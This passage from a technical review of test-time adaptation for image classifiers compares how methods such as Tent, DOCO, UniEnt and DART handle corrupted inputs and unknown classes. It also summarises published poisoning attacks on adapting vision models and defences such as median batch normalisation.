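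The mixtures are also simpler than a real stream. Most tests keep the share of unknowns constant and high, whereas a road camera might see thousands of cars for every deer. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that adaptation does less harm when unknowns are rarer. In all of these streams, unknowns also appear early and keep appearing, so the tests don't measure how well a model flags its first unknown after adapting to known classes for hours.

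## Can a hostile sender use adaptation to corrupt the model?

A hostile sender can corrupt the labels an adapting model gives to other people's inputs. Several experiments have shown this with attackers who control only a small part of the stream. The researchers counted wrong labels but not missed unknowns or false alarms, so it is still unclear whether the same attacks make a model miss unknown classes.

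Frozen models can be attacked too. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) altered images to mislead standard detectors and found that they failed completely, as measured by AUROC. But if a model's weights are frozen and it keeps no memory of earlier inputs, an altered image doesn't change how it handles later ones.

### Two routes to another person's input

One way to attack an adapting model is through the statistics that images in a batch share. By altering these statistics, a hostile image can change the label the model gives someone else's image, even if no weights change. The attacker's image has to be in the same batch as the victim's, and the effect ends with that batch.

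The attacker's other route is to corrupt what the model keeps between batches, either updated weights or a running average of the statistics. This affects later inputs from any sender, so the attacker and the victim need not share a batch. But harmless inputs that arrive afterwards also update the model and can undo some of the damage.

How hostile images can affect predictions depends on the system. In a transformer running Tent, they can affect only later batches, because layer normalisation uses no statistics from other images and Tent predicts before it updates. If a system updates before it predicts, hostile images can also affect their own batch through the updated weights.

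### The first attacks

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, studied attacks within a single batch. They assumed a powerful attacker, such as a malicious insider, who knows the model's current weights and can read the other images in the batch. In each trial, the attacker tried to make the model give one chosen image a chosen wrong label without altering that image. Batches held 200 images with corruptions of medium severity.

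| Dataset | Hostile images in the batch | Success, batch statistics only | Success, Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20 | 55.5% | 45.7% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 92.8% | 83.9% |
| ImageNet-C | 5 | 80.8% | 75.7% |
| ImageNet-C | 10 | 99.5% | 98.7% |

The attack exploited only the batch statistics, and Tent's weight updates did little to weaken it. Wu and colleagues also tried to make the model misclassify all the other images in the batch at once. With 20 hostile images out of 200, the error rate on the remaining ImageNet-C images rose from 47.8% to 79.0% when the model recomputed its statistics without updating its weights.

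Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, studied how hostile inputs affect a model's predictions on later inputs. Their attacker knows which adaptation method is in use and has data similar to the training set, but can't see the model's weights or answers. In their most striking result, ten hostile images cut a CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy on uncorrupted images from 76.2% to 41.8%. The classifier used DUA, an adaptation method that keeps running averages of the normalisation statistics.

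Tent was much harder to damage. Sending 8,000 hostile images in 40 batches lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by 12.5 points on foggy images and 15.2 points on images with altered contrast. When each incoming image had a 20% chance of being hostile, Tent's accuracy fell by 2.9 to 11.6 points, depending on the test images.

Accuracy depended heavily on the order in which the images arrived. On blurred images, DUA ended with 66.2% accuracy if 500 hostile images came before 500 harmless ones, but with 44.4% if they came after. The frozen model's accuracy was 58.1%. Cong and colleagues conclude that the model will recover if enough harmless images follow, though a temporary failure could still cause an accident.

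### How much access does an attacker need?

*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that these early studies may exaggerate the risk. A cloud service does not normally show users its current weights or each other's images. An attacker also can't expect to send all the hostile images before adaptation begins. Su and colleagues describe the attack by Cong and colleagues as working this way, but their description is incomplete, since Cong and colleagues also tested mixed streams and models that had already adapted.

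In Su and colleagues' own tests, the attacker knows the architecture and the starting weights, as anyone would if the operator had deployed a public model. Otherwise, the attacker sees only the answers to the images they send. Su and colleagues modified the two earlier attacks to work within these limits and compared them with two of their own. The table gives error rates on other users' CIFAR-10-C images, at the highest severity and without resets. The frozen model's error rate was 43.8%.

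| Method | No attack | Wu and colleagues' attack, adapted | Cong and colleagues' attack, adapted | Stronger of the two new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.7% | 26.0% | 33.8% | 73.9% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 18.9% | 23.4% | 45.2% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 18.8% | 19.1% |

Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation is more robust than earlier work suggested. That is fair for CoTTA and ROID, which both use slowly changing averages of the weights, but their attack made Tent far worse than a frozen model. On ImageNet-C, however, the same attack raised Tent's error rate from 63.5% to 78.0%, which was still below the frozen model's 82.1%.

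Later attacks assume even less about the attacker's access or are harder to notice. *R.I.P* (2024) attacks continual adaptation without access to the weights, other users' images or the training data, but only aims to degrade performance on at least one class. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends the threat to federated personalisation, where participants adapt models without pooling their data.

*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) considers an attacker who wants the model to misbehave only on images that carry a chosen mark, such as a small patch on an object. The attacker knows the starting weights but not the adaptation method, the current weights or anyone else's images. The hostile images and the marked ones must be in the same batch, and the service updates the model before it predicts.

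Across three datasets, two kinds of mark and five adaptation methods, 67% to 97% of marked images received the attacker's label. Without an attack, at most 3.6% did. The mix of predicted labels stayed close to normal, so an operator who watched only for a sudden rise in one label would probably miss the attack.

| Study | What the attacker knows about the model | Sees other users' images? | What the attacker tries to damage |
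|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Current weights | Yes | One chosen image, or the whole batch |
| Cong and colleagues | Adaptation method, similar training data | No | General accuracy |
| Su and colleagues | Starting weights, answers to own images | No | General accuracy |
| *R.I.P* | No weights | No | At least one class |
| Nguyen and Nguyen | Starting weights | No | Images with a chosen mark |

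### Replacing the mean with the median

One extreme value can move a mean as far as an attacker likes. If 199 values in a batch average 0 and one is 600, the mean is 3. A median barely moves, because it depends on the order of the values and not on their size. *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces the batch mean with the batch median, and proves that hostile images cannot push the median arbitrarily far if they make up less than half the batch.

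If the harmless values follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and 20% of the batch is hostile, the hostile values can push the batch median at most 0.32 above the harmless values' centre. This happens when every hostile value is enormous, which puts the median at the harmless values' 62.5th percentile (0.5/0.8). The table lists this limit alongside the success rates that Park and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10-C, using a version of Wu and colleagues' attack on one chosen image.

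| Hostile images out of 200 | Farthest the median can move | Success with the mean | Success with the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 21.6% | 7.1% |
| 20 | 0.14 | 42.0% | 10.3% |
| 40 | 0.32 | 84.0% | 19.2% |
| 60 | 0.57 | 96.7% | 26.8% |
| 80 | 0.97 | 99.5% | 38.3% |

The defence lowers accuracy only slightly when nobody attacks. The error rate rose from 14.9% to 15.2% on CIFAR-10-C and from 66.6% to 69.6% on ImageNet-C. But MedBN still measures spread by averaging squared deviations, so the single value of 600 would inflate the standard deviation from 1 to about 42. Park and colleagues also tried using a median for the spread, which defended well but lowered accuracy substantially.

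Nguyen and Nguyen's attack still succeeded about 80% of the time against MedBN. They argue that the median mainly makes hostile images harder to compute, and that images prepared against ordinary batch normalisation still work. This result is not directly comparable with the 19.2% above, because Nguyen and Nguyen's victim images carry the attacker's mark, while Park and colleagues' are unaltered.

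Wu and colleagues had earlier proposed blending the batch statistics with the stored ones from training, which test inputs cannot change. With a 60% weight on the stored statistics and a source model trained to resist altered images, the attack's success rate on ImageNet-C fell to about 20% when 20 of 200 images were hostile. They warn that an attack with more hostile images could still succeed.

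### Filters, averaging and several views

Filters that discard uncertain inputs offer weak protection, because an attacker can send images that the model labels confidently. Park and colleagues put 40 hostile images in each batch of 200 and applied two such filters. Hostile images still made up at least 15% of what remained, compared with 20% before filtering. In Nguyen and Nguyen's test, the model was more confident (had lower entropy) on the hostile images than on the harmless ones.

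Su and colleagues added defences one at a time to plain entropy minimisation on CIFAR-10-C. One of their attacks uses images that leave the model uncertain, and the other uses images that it confidently mislabels.

| Defences in use | Error, uncertain images | Error, confident images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| Entropy filter | 35.9% | 46.2% |
| Filter and altered copies of each image | 20.1% | 24.0% |
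| Filter, altered copies and slow averaging of weights | 19.8% | 20.2% |

The full combination brought the error rate almost back to the 19.7% that Tent had without an attack. Restoring randomly chosen weights to their starting values helped on its own but added nothing to the other three.

These attacks were not designed to defeat the combination, and slow averaging has since proved less secure than it first seemed. Nguyen and Nguyen's attack had a success rate of about 13% against CoTTA, which uses slow averaging, but a simple change to the hostile images raised this to about 41%. Gao and colleagues found that CoTTA can also break down on a long stream with no attacker present.

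SAFER, a defence that Koziak and Guo (2026) present in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, compares the features of each image with those of four altered copies. It drops whichever of the five images agrees least with the others and pools the remaining predictions, and the adaptation method then learns from the pooled prediction. Koziak and Guo consider an attacker who has no access to the deployed model and prepares hostile images on a substitute.

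They tested it on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | No attack | Half the images hostile | All images hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 85.4% | 53.1% | 27.8% |
| Tent with JPEG compression | 84.6% | 80.1% | 75.8% |
| Tent with SAFER | 84.6% | 80.8% | 79.8% |

Most of Tent's loss in the last column would have occurred without adaptation. The frozen model fell from 80.1% to 37.6% on the same images, because the attack also misleads a model directly. Accuracy here includes the hostile images, so the test does not isolate harm to other senders. This may be why JPEG compression did well, although Cong and colleagues found it ineffective at protecting later inputs. MedBN needs a harmless majority, so, as expected, it did not help when every image was hostile (25.0%).

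SAFER processes five views of every image, which multiplies the computation accordingly. It also failed against an attack designed with knowledge of the defence, so its good results apply only to attackers who don't know how it works.

### Would the alarm fail too?

None of these studies of attacks on adapting classifiers measured how well the model flagged unknown classes. They report accuracy, error rates or how often the attacker's label appeared. Given how the attacks work, they probably harm detection too, but this is an inference.

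Detectors compute their scores from the same features and logits that the attacks disturb. A hostile sender who shifts the batch mean could therefore cause false alarms at a fixed threshold, as a change of domain did in the earlier Gaussian example. The sender could also try to get an image of a deer accepted as a car by choosing the other images in its batch.

The published success rates don't measure how often that would work, because an attack on a label succeeds as soon as the wrong class ranks first. If that class has a probability of only 40%, a detector with a 70% threshold would still flag the image. But an attack aimed at the OOD score could do more harm than one aimed at labels. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* found this for a frozen system, where attacking the classification was a weak test of the detector.

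The closest available measurements come from experiments with ordinary unknowns, images that nobody designed to cause harm. In most of these experiments, Tent flagged unknowns less well than the source model did. Li and Shelhamer also found that methods built for streams containing unknowns still let some of them into their updates. But their tests with SAR showed that accuracy and detection don't always fall together, so the error rates above don't by themselves establish a loss of detection.

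Detectors that store test inputs can be corrupted even if the classifier stays frozen. Once an unknown input is stored under the wrong label, it can make the detector more likely to store similar unknowns under the wrong label too. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) models this feedback as a random process with a critical threshold and finds no limit on such contamination in two existing methods, AdaODD and OODD. It proposes a gate that restricts what enters the store, and proves a bound on the share of wrong entries that holds for any order of inputs and any proportion of contaminated ones.

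## Can a model learn only from the inputs it recognises?

A filter can reduce how much an adapting model learns from unknown inputs, but every filter that researchers have measured lets some through. The filter has to separate known inputs from unknown ones, which is the detector's own task, and it usually does so with features or probabilities from the model that the update is changing. It can reject a foggy car, so that the model learns nothing about fog from that car, or admit a horse that the model labels a cyclist, which makes the model more confident in labelling horses as cyclists.

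### How the filters choose

OSTTA, the method of Lee, Das and colleagues, drops an image if the model's confidence in it falls after adaptation. Each update combines the gradients from all the images in a batch. If most of the images belong to known classes, the update should raise confidence in known images, while an unknown image whose gradient points in another direction may lose confidence. The "wisdom of crowds" in their title refers to this effect. The rule should work less well when unknown images make up half the batch.

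SoTTA has a simpler rule. The model learns from a memory that stores only images whose top softmax probability is high enough. STAMP also learns from a memory, which holds images with low entropy and consistent labels, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Hu, Bian and colleagues, 2026).

UniEnt, the method of Gao and colleagues, sorts the whole batch into two groups.

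1. It measures how far each image's features lie from the nearest class prototype, a vector that represents a known class. The distance is one minus the cosine similarity.
2. It fits two bell curves to the distances in the batch.
3. It assigns each image to the curve that better explains its distance. Images closer to the prototypes count as known and the others as unknown.

A variant, UniEnt+, weights images by their estimated probability of being known, which softens the effect of sorting errors.

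Splitting a batch always produces two groups, even when the batch contains no unknown inputs. On CIFAR-10-C without unknowns, Li and Shelhamer found that UniEnt labelled 83.8% of images correctly, compared with 87.9% for Tent, the method it builds on. OSTTA and SoTTA, which don't split the batch this way, both reached 87.7%. On ImageNet-C without unknowns, however, UniEnt reached 37.3%, compared with 9.6% for Tent.

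### How often are the filters right?

Li and Shelhamer also checked each filter's decisions on CIFAR-10-C mixed with an equal number of corrupted images of house numbers. They counted a known image as a success only if the filter admitted it and the model labelled it correctly, so the first column of figures understates how many known images the filters admit. The third column gives the possible share of unknowns among the admitted images, calculated from these results and each method's overall accuracy.

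| Method | Known images admitted and labelled correctly | Unknown images rejected | Unknown share of admitted images | AUROC after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAR | 81.9% | 9.0% | 49–53% | 80.9% |
| SoTTA | 61.4% | 68.0% | 30–34% | 68.1% |
| OSTTA | 52.0% | 52.6% | 41–48% | 74.5% |
| UniEnt | 68.5% | 77.0% | 21–25% | 87.2% |

OSTTA's filter did little better than random selection. Unknown inputs made up half of each batch before filtering and more than 40% afterwards. UniEnt's filter cut their share by about half.

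A more accurate filter did not always lead to better detection. SAR's filter rejected only 9% of the unknowns, but its AUROC was almost 13 points higher than SoTTA's, which was also below Tent's 70.0%. This is probably because SoTTA admits the unknowns that the model is already most confident about, and then makes the model more confident about them.

The adapted models could often separate known from unknown images better than their own filters did. Li and Shelhamer applied a single entropy threshold to each adapted model and averaged its success rates on known and unknown images. For UniEnt, the average was 77.4% with the threshold and 72.8% with its own filter. For OSTTA, it was 67.3% with the threshold and 52.3% with the filter. SoTTA's filter did better than the threshold, averaging 64.7% compared with 58.5%.

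To find the limit of what such scores can do, Zhao and colleagues tried every possible threshold and used the true labels to pick the best one. They compared it with a split based on two bell curves. The table gives the share of images each rule sorted correctly.

| Sorting rule | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Tiny-ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bell curves | 74.7% | 70.7% | 59.2% | 55.4% |
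| Best entropy threshold | 76.0% | 70.2% | 59.9% | 67.1% |
| Best energy threshold | 75.4% | 68.8% | 60.5% | 65.4% |

An operator has no labels with which to find the best threshold, and even that threshold misplaced about a quarter of the CIFAR-10-C images and a third of the ImageNet-C images. (The ImageNet-C figures are all multiples of 1/240, so that test may have been small.)

### Lowering entropy for some images and raising it for others

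UniEnt learns from both groups. Let K be the images sorted as known, U those sorted as unknown, H the entropy of a prediction and p̄ the average prediction over the batch. Hu and colleagues write a loss of this type as

L = (mean of H over K) − α₀ (mean of H over U) − α₁ H(p̄)

Minimising L makes predictions more confident for K and less confident for U. The last term encourages varied predictions across the batch, which discourages the model from assigning most inputs to a few classes. The weights α₀ and α₁ set the strength of the second and third terms.

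The deer with logits 2, 1 and 1 has a top probability of 57.6%. One step of size 1 on its logits to raise its entropy lowers that probability to 48.5%, which makes the deer easier to flag. But if the filter wrongly puts a foggy car in U, the same step lowers the model's confidence in that car, for example from 65% to 54%, so the car looks more like an unknown the next time.

Zhao and colleagues argue that imperfect sorting sets the two entropy terms against each other. Their method, ROSETTA, replaces the term that raises entropy with two others:

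L = L_K + γ₁ L_ang + γ₂ L_norm

L_ang = mean over K of 1 − cos(a(x), μ_c)

L_norm = mean over U of Σ |a_j(x)|, summed over the features j

Here L_K is the loss above without its middle term, a(x) is the image's feature vector, and μ_c is a running average of the feature vectors of images labelled c. The angular term, L_ang, turns the feature vectors of likely known images towards their class average, so the model can gain confidence without lengthening them. The norm term, L_norm, shortens the feature vectors of likely unknown images. Halving the length of the deer's feature vector would lower its logits to 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and its confidence to 45.2%, and would raise its energy score from −2.55 to −1.79.

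Zhao and colleagues added the terms to Tent one at a time.

| Loss | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C AUROC | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | CIFAR-100-C AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 79.4% | 65.4% | 54.7% | 65.0% |
| L_K | 85.0% | 81.8% | 59.3% | 86.1% |
| L_K and angular term | 85.7% | 85.6% | 60.9% | 86.0% |
| All three terms | 84.3% | 93.8% | 59.2% | 91.8% |

The filter and the variety term together produced more than half the gain in AUROC. The norm term produced most of the rest, but it lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10-C and 1.7 on CIFAR-100-C, so ROSETTA reduces the conflict between the two tasks but does not remove it.

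UniEnt, also built on Tent, had an AUROC of 92.3% on the same CIFAR-10-C mixture, close to ROSETTA's 93.8%. Both did much worse on ImageNet-C mixed with ImageNet-O-C, where AUROC was 49.6% for the source model, 55.9% with batch statistics alone, 56.3% with UniEnt and 57.4% with ROSETTA. At a threshold that accepted 95% of known images, UniEnt and ROSETTA also accepted about 95% of the unknown ones.

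There is little evidence beyond tests on artificial corruptions. Zhao and colleagues added ROSETTA to AEO, a method for video and sound, and tested the combination on recordings of actions. AUROC was higher than the source model's in all four tests, with the largest gain, from 22.5% to 63.4%, in the shift from humans to cartoons. They also tested ROSETTA on labelling the pixels of real street photographs taken in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. It improved on Tent's overlap with the correct labels by at most 0.25 percentage points, and they did not report detection results there.

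COME changes the entropy objective itself. It treats the logits as evidence, so the model is uncertain when the evidence for every class is weak. It also limits how quickly confidence can grow.

### Removing the effect of fog from unknown images too

DOCO, Yang and colleagues' method, leaves the transformer's weights unchanged and learns a prompt of eight extra input vectors. For each batch after the first, it does the following:

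1. **Measure distances.** It runs the images through the network with the current prompt and measures each image's distance from the nearest class weights.
2. **Split the batch.** A standard clustering method, k-means, divides the distances into two groups. The closer group counts as known.
3. **Label the likely known images.** These predictions use the current prompt.
4. **Update the prompt.** DOCO takes one gradient step, using only the likely known images.
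5. **Process the likely unknown images again.** These predictions use the new prompt.

The update in step 4 lowers the loss

L = ‖μ − μ_S‖ + ‖σ − σ_S‖ + β ‖C_p − C_raw‖

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the batch's features, and μ_S and σ_S are the values for 300 unlabelled training images. C_p and C_raw are tables of the cosine similarity between every pair of images, with and without the prompt. The first two terms move the features back towards their clear-day range. But a batch that contains only cats and dogs should not have the same average features as 1,000 classes. The third term therefore discourages the prompt from distorting the relations between images just to match the averages.

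Step 5 relies on Yang and colleagues' assumption that fog shifts the features of every image in a batch by the same offset, so a prompt that removes the offset from cars should also remove it from deer. A car that the split misplaced can then move back towards its class, while a deer stands out more clearly.

The split still depends on the adaptation, because a better prompt makes the groups easier to separate. Cleaner groups then improve the next prompt, but a bad split could make it worse. To see how much the method depends on the split, Yang and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-C with parts removed. The source model's H-score was 56.4%.

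| Similarity term | Batch split | New prompt for likely unknowns | H-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 64.0% |
| Yes | No | No | 67.6% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 65.9% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 68.5% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 70.1% |

With the similarity term, splitting the batch lowered the H-score from 67.6% to 65.9% unless the likely unknowns also received the new prompt. Keeping unknowns out of the update therefore doesn't fully explain DOCO's success. In a version that updated normalisation layers instead of a prompt, splitting the batch by itself raised the H-score from 62.5% to 63.9%, and the full method reached 68.1%.

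### Gains on ImageNet-C and LAION-C

Yang and colleagues compared these methods in their continual test, where half the stream was unknown. They combined UniEnt with EATA and tried COME with both EATA and SAR.

| Method | ImageNet-C accuracy | ImageNet-C AUROC | LAION-C accuracy | LAION-C AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 49.8% | 68.0% | 16.2% | 55.2% |
| OSTTA | 56.2% | 61.9% | 16.2% | 50.4% |
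| STAMP | 51.9% | 73.8% | 15.9% | 54.8% |
| COME with EATA | 58.3% | 75.5% | 15.5% | 57.4% |
| COME with SAR | 40.9% | 63.0% | 0.1% | 51.0% |
| UniEnt with EATA | 57.8% | 77.0% | 23.8% | 60.8% |
| DOCO | 61.5% | 82.7% | 25.4% | 64.9% |

On ImageNet-C, UniEnt and DOCO improved both accuracy and detection. Adding UniEnt to EATA raised AUROC by almost ten points from 67.3%. OSTTA improved accuracy but made detection worse, which is consistent with its weak filter. COME helped when combined with EATA but failed with SAR, so its benefit depends on the method it is added to.

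Filters are not the only route to such gains, since DPCore, which has no filter, came within a point of UniEnt's AUROC.

DOCO kept its advantage when unknowns made up only 10% of the stream. Its AUROC was 79.8%, compared with 79.3% for DPCore, 75.1% for UniEnt and 67.9% for the source model. DOCO took about twice as long to run as Tent.

Every method performed poorly on LAION-C. DOCO mislabelled about three-quarters of the known-class images and separated known from unknown images poorly, with an AUROC of 64.9%. When the unknown images came from SSB-Hard, whose classes resemble the known ones, its AUROC was 53.7%, slightly below the source model's 54.8%.

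### An image can pass the filter and still get the wrong label

Bian and colleagues prove that DOCO's loss can fall to zero while every label is wrong. Their counterexample has four classes and two features. The table applies it to the road scene, with trucks as the fourth class.

| True class | Class weights and clear-day features | Features in fog | Label in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | Pedestrian |
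| Pedestrian | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | Car |
| Cyclist | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | Truck |
| Truck | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | Cyclist |

Suppose fog reverses every feature vector. A batch with one image of each class still has the same mean and standard deviation as in clear weather. If the prompt leaves the foggy features as they are, the similarities between images are also unchanged. Every term of the loss is then zero, so training doesn't adjust the prompt to correct the labels. Each image's feature vector also points exactly in the direction of some class's weights, so its distance is zero and the image is treated as perfectly familiar.

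Real fog is unlikely to reverse features so neatly. The example shows only that matching averages and preserving similarities cannot guarantee correct labels. To see whether the problem arises in practice, Bian and colleagues tracked DOCO on a stream of four corruptions. Its loss fell at all 27 points they checked, but the correct class's lead over a rival class shrank in 51.9% of 865 comparisons.

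In another stream, they used a version of DOCO with smoother updates. Of the 16,668 predictions it made on known-class images that it had correctly sorted as known, 4,239 (25.4%) were wrong. Their other figures imply that it sorted roughly 11,000 predictions on known-class images, about 40% of all known-class predictions, as unknown. Of those, 8,085 (about 74%) were wrong. The filter therefore tended to keep images the model already labelled correctly and exclude those it had most to learn from. Under Averly and Chao's definition, however, many of these exclusions would be correct, because the classifier mislabelled the images.

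Bian and colleagues' remedy, ClassReST, adds a small network that corrects the transformer's features after its third block. They train this network before deployment on pairs of clean and corrupted images with known labels. The training target is the correct class's lead over its closest rivals in the clean image. The network stays fixed during deployment while the prompt continues to adapt.

With the prompt held in the same state, switching on the correction raised accuracy by 5.5 points and AUROC by 2.2 points. Among images already sorted as known, it fixed 636 wrong labels and changed 268 correct ones to wrong ones. About 23% of these images were still mislabelled afterwards. On a stream that mixed four corruptions in every batch, the complete system reached 61.0% accuracy and 78.1% AUROC, compared with 54.1% and 73.0% for DOCO. The gains were smaller when the four corruptions came one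 after another, at 2.8 points of accuracy and 1.1 points of AUROC.

The remedy needs labelled training images and a way to corrupt them in advance. How well it works in unfamiliar weather will depend on how closely the training corruptions resemble that weather.

### Should the prototypes move with the domain?

UniEnt and DOCO measure distance from class prototypes that are fixed after training, so a change of domain can move known images away from them. In *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation*, Lin, Pan and colleagues (2026) let the prototypes move with the images. Their method starts from neural collapse, a pattern that often appears at the end of training. The features of each class gather tightly around their mean, the class means spread out evenly, and each mean lines up with the classifier's weights for that class. The weights can therefore serve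 as the initial prototypes, so training images aren't needed to compute them.

Their method, ReNC, finds the threshold that makes the distances within each of the two groups as similar as possible. Lin and colleagues prefer this to UniEnt's bell curves because the distances they plotted were not bell-shaped. ReNC then updates the prototype c of each class that appears among the admitted images:

c_new = κ c_old + (1 − κ) c_batch

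where c_batch is the average of the features assigned to that class. The weight κ is larger when the batch contains fewer such images, so one odd image has little influence, and the prototypes of absent classes don't move.

Lin and colleagues score a method by the harmonic mean of two rates: the share of known images it accepts and labels correctly, and the share of unknown images it rejects. On ImageNet-C, with house numbers as the unknown images, the score was 20.4% for the source model, 25.1% for UniEnt, 33.9% for EATA and 53.4% for ReNC. Holding ReNC's prototypes fixed lowered its score to 36.4%, so most of its advantage over the other methods came from moving the prototypes.

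House numbers differ from ImageNet photographs in much more than their class, and the other unknowns in that test, handwritten digits and random noise, differ even more. In a harder test, CIFAR-10-C against CIFAR-100-C, ReNC scored 72.6%, less than a point above the next-best method and 4.5 points above the source model.

The evidence for neural collapse as the explanation is weaker than the evidence for moving prototypes. On a measure of how widely features scatter around their class means, where zero is complete collapse, the CIFAR-10 network scored 0.17 and the ImageNet network 2.33. ReNC starts from the assumption that features have collapsed, yet its gains were largest on ImageNet, where that assumption fitted worst. UniEnt and OSTTA usually scored below Tent, but this comparison needs care because Lin and colleagues had given Tent the filter from ReNC.

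Hu and colleagues offer a partial way out of the circularity. Their method, UAPA, measures distance from the class prototypes with a reference copy of the source model, whose weights never change. It combines this distance with an uncertainty score from the adapting model's logits z:

U = C / Σ (log(1 + exp(z_c)) + 1), summed over the C classes

The clear-day car gets an uncertainty score of 0.33 and the deer 0.39. UAPA then rescales the scores within each batch to run from about 0 to 1, so a familiar car can receive the highest uncertainty if every other image in its batch scores lower. After sorting the images, UAPA applies the two-sided entropy loss, pulls likely known features towards moving prototypes, and pushes likely unknown features away from them.

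UAPA's average AUROC on the two CIFAR mixtures with house numbers was 94.7%, compared with 90.1% for UniEnt. Replacing UAPA's filter with one like UniEnt's lowered the average by only 0.7 points, so the other parts of the method account for most of the difference. UAPA's lead was smaller when Hu and colleagues held out a fifth of the CIFAR classes as unknowns. Its AUROC was then 64.3%, compared with about 62% for both UniEnt and batch statistics alone.

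A method's score can differ between research groups by more than these leads. On CIFAR-10-C with house numbers, ROSETTA's AUROC was 93.8% in Zhao and colleagues' test but 85.1% in Hu and colleagues'. EATA's was 84.3% in the first test and 55.4% in the second, while UniEnt's was nearly the same in both. Zhao and colleagues used batches of 200 and Hu and colleagues used batches of 100, which may explain some of the gap.

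### Changing the output instead of filtering

Li and Shelhamer's sigmoid baseline avoids the circularity by not using a filter. Each class has its own probability, and lowering the entropy raises probabilities above 50% and reduces those below, so it need not strengthen any class.

Suppose the deer has sigmoid probabilities of 40%, 20% and 20%. One step of size 1 on its logits lowers them to about 38%, 17% and 17%, so the deer looks less like every known class. But if the model gives a horse a 90% probability of being a cyclist, the step raises that probability. The method therefore works only if most unknown inputs start below 50% for every class.

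The change needs few extra computing resources, since Tent took about 175 milliseconds per batch with either output and used less than 2% more memory with sigmoids. But the last layer must be retrained, because accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 93.9% to 89.3% without retraining.

Li and Shelhamer tested on CIFAR-10-C, with house numbers as the unknown images. They set the threshold on the top probability that gave the best average success rate on known and unknown images. Tent with sigmoids averaged 74.8%, close to the 77.5% of UniEnt, which sorts every batch. Ordinary Tent averaged 62.0%.

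On ImageNet-C with ImageNet-O-C, where Tent failed with either output, UniEnt kept accuracy at 35.5%, but its AUROC was only 50.1%. On the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R, sigmoids raised Tent's AUROC from 51.4% to 56.6% but lowered its accuracy from 41.0% to 33.3%. UniEnt's AUROC there was 39.2%. SoTTA had the highest AUROC, 78.0%, although it had been the worst of these methods on the house numbers.

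## Can the detector adapt instead of the classifier?

A detector can adapt to a changing stream while the classifier's weights stay fixed, and in some tests this separates known from unknown images much better than any fixed score. But such a detector has to estimate which inputs are unknown before it can learn from them, and those estimates can be wrong. It also has little to learn from when unknowns are rare, and it does not correct the classifier's wrong labels on foggy images.

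### How DART follows the stream

DART, the method of Lee, Yang and colleagues, looks for the direction that separates known from unknown images without using labels. At several layers of the network, it stores two prototypes: the average features of the images it takes to be known and of those it takes to be unknown.

DART builds its initial prototypes from the first batch. It computes each image's maximum softmax probability and splits the batch with Otsu's method, which picks the cut-off that minimizes variation within the two groups. The higher-probability group gives the known prototype, and the other group gives the unknown one. For every later batch, DART does the following at each layer.

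1. **Score the images.** If an image's features lie at distance d_K from the known prototype and d_U from the unknown one, its score is 1 − d_K/(d_K + d_U). The score is 1 at the known prototype, 0 at the unknown one and 0.5 halfway between them.
2. **Split the batch.** Otsu's method divides the images by this score.
3. **Drop outliers.** DART ignores images that lie unusually far from their own group's prototype.
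4. **Move the prototypes.** Each new prototype is 0.8 times the old one plus 0.2 times the current group's average.

An image's final score is the average of its scores at the different layers.

Suppose the prototypes start at 0 for cars and 4 for deer, the clear-day averages in the earlier one-feature example, and fog then subtracts 1 from every value. A typical car, now at −1, scores 1 − 1/6, or 83%, and a typical deer, now at 3, scores 25%. The prototypes then move to −0.2 and 3.8, so they are better placed if the fog thickens. But if the fog instead subtracts 3 all at once, the car scores 70% and the deer 75%, which is the wrong order. With more features, a jump at right angles to the line between the prototypes would do less harm, because cars would still be nearer to the known prototype and deer nearer to the unknown one.

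A bad split can also sustain itself. If most of the deer end up in the known group, their average becomes the known prototype, and more deer are then assigned to that group. DART checks for this every tenth batch, using the average features of the images with high softmax confidence as a reference. It swaps the two prototypes if the known one is more than twice as far from the reference as the unknown one and also points in a less similar direction.

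### What DART gains

On corrupted ImageNet with the RegNetY network, DART had an FPR95 of 19%, compared with 59% for ODIN, the best of the 19 other detectors. DART also had the highest AUROC on clean ImageNet, at 96.1%, so following the stream did not hurt its performance there.

Using several layers mainly makes the detector steadier. On corrupted CIFAR-100 with corrupted textures as the unknowns, the standard deviation of AUROC across the 15 corruptions was 17 points, compared with 26 for the best single layer. Swapping the prototypes when necessary raised average AUROC on corrupted CIFAR-100 from 74.3% to 77.7%, with most of the gain coming when house numbers or textures were the unknowns.

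The choice of score for DART's initial split matters a great deal under corruption. With ResNet-50 on corrupted ImageNet, DART's AUROC was 88.0% with softmax, 84.4% with the energy score, and 93.8% with ODIN. On clean images, it was about 95% with all three.

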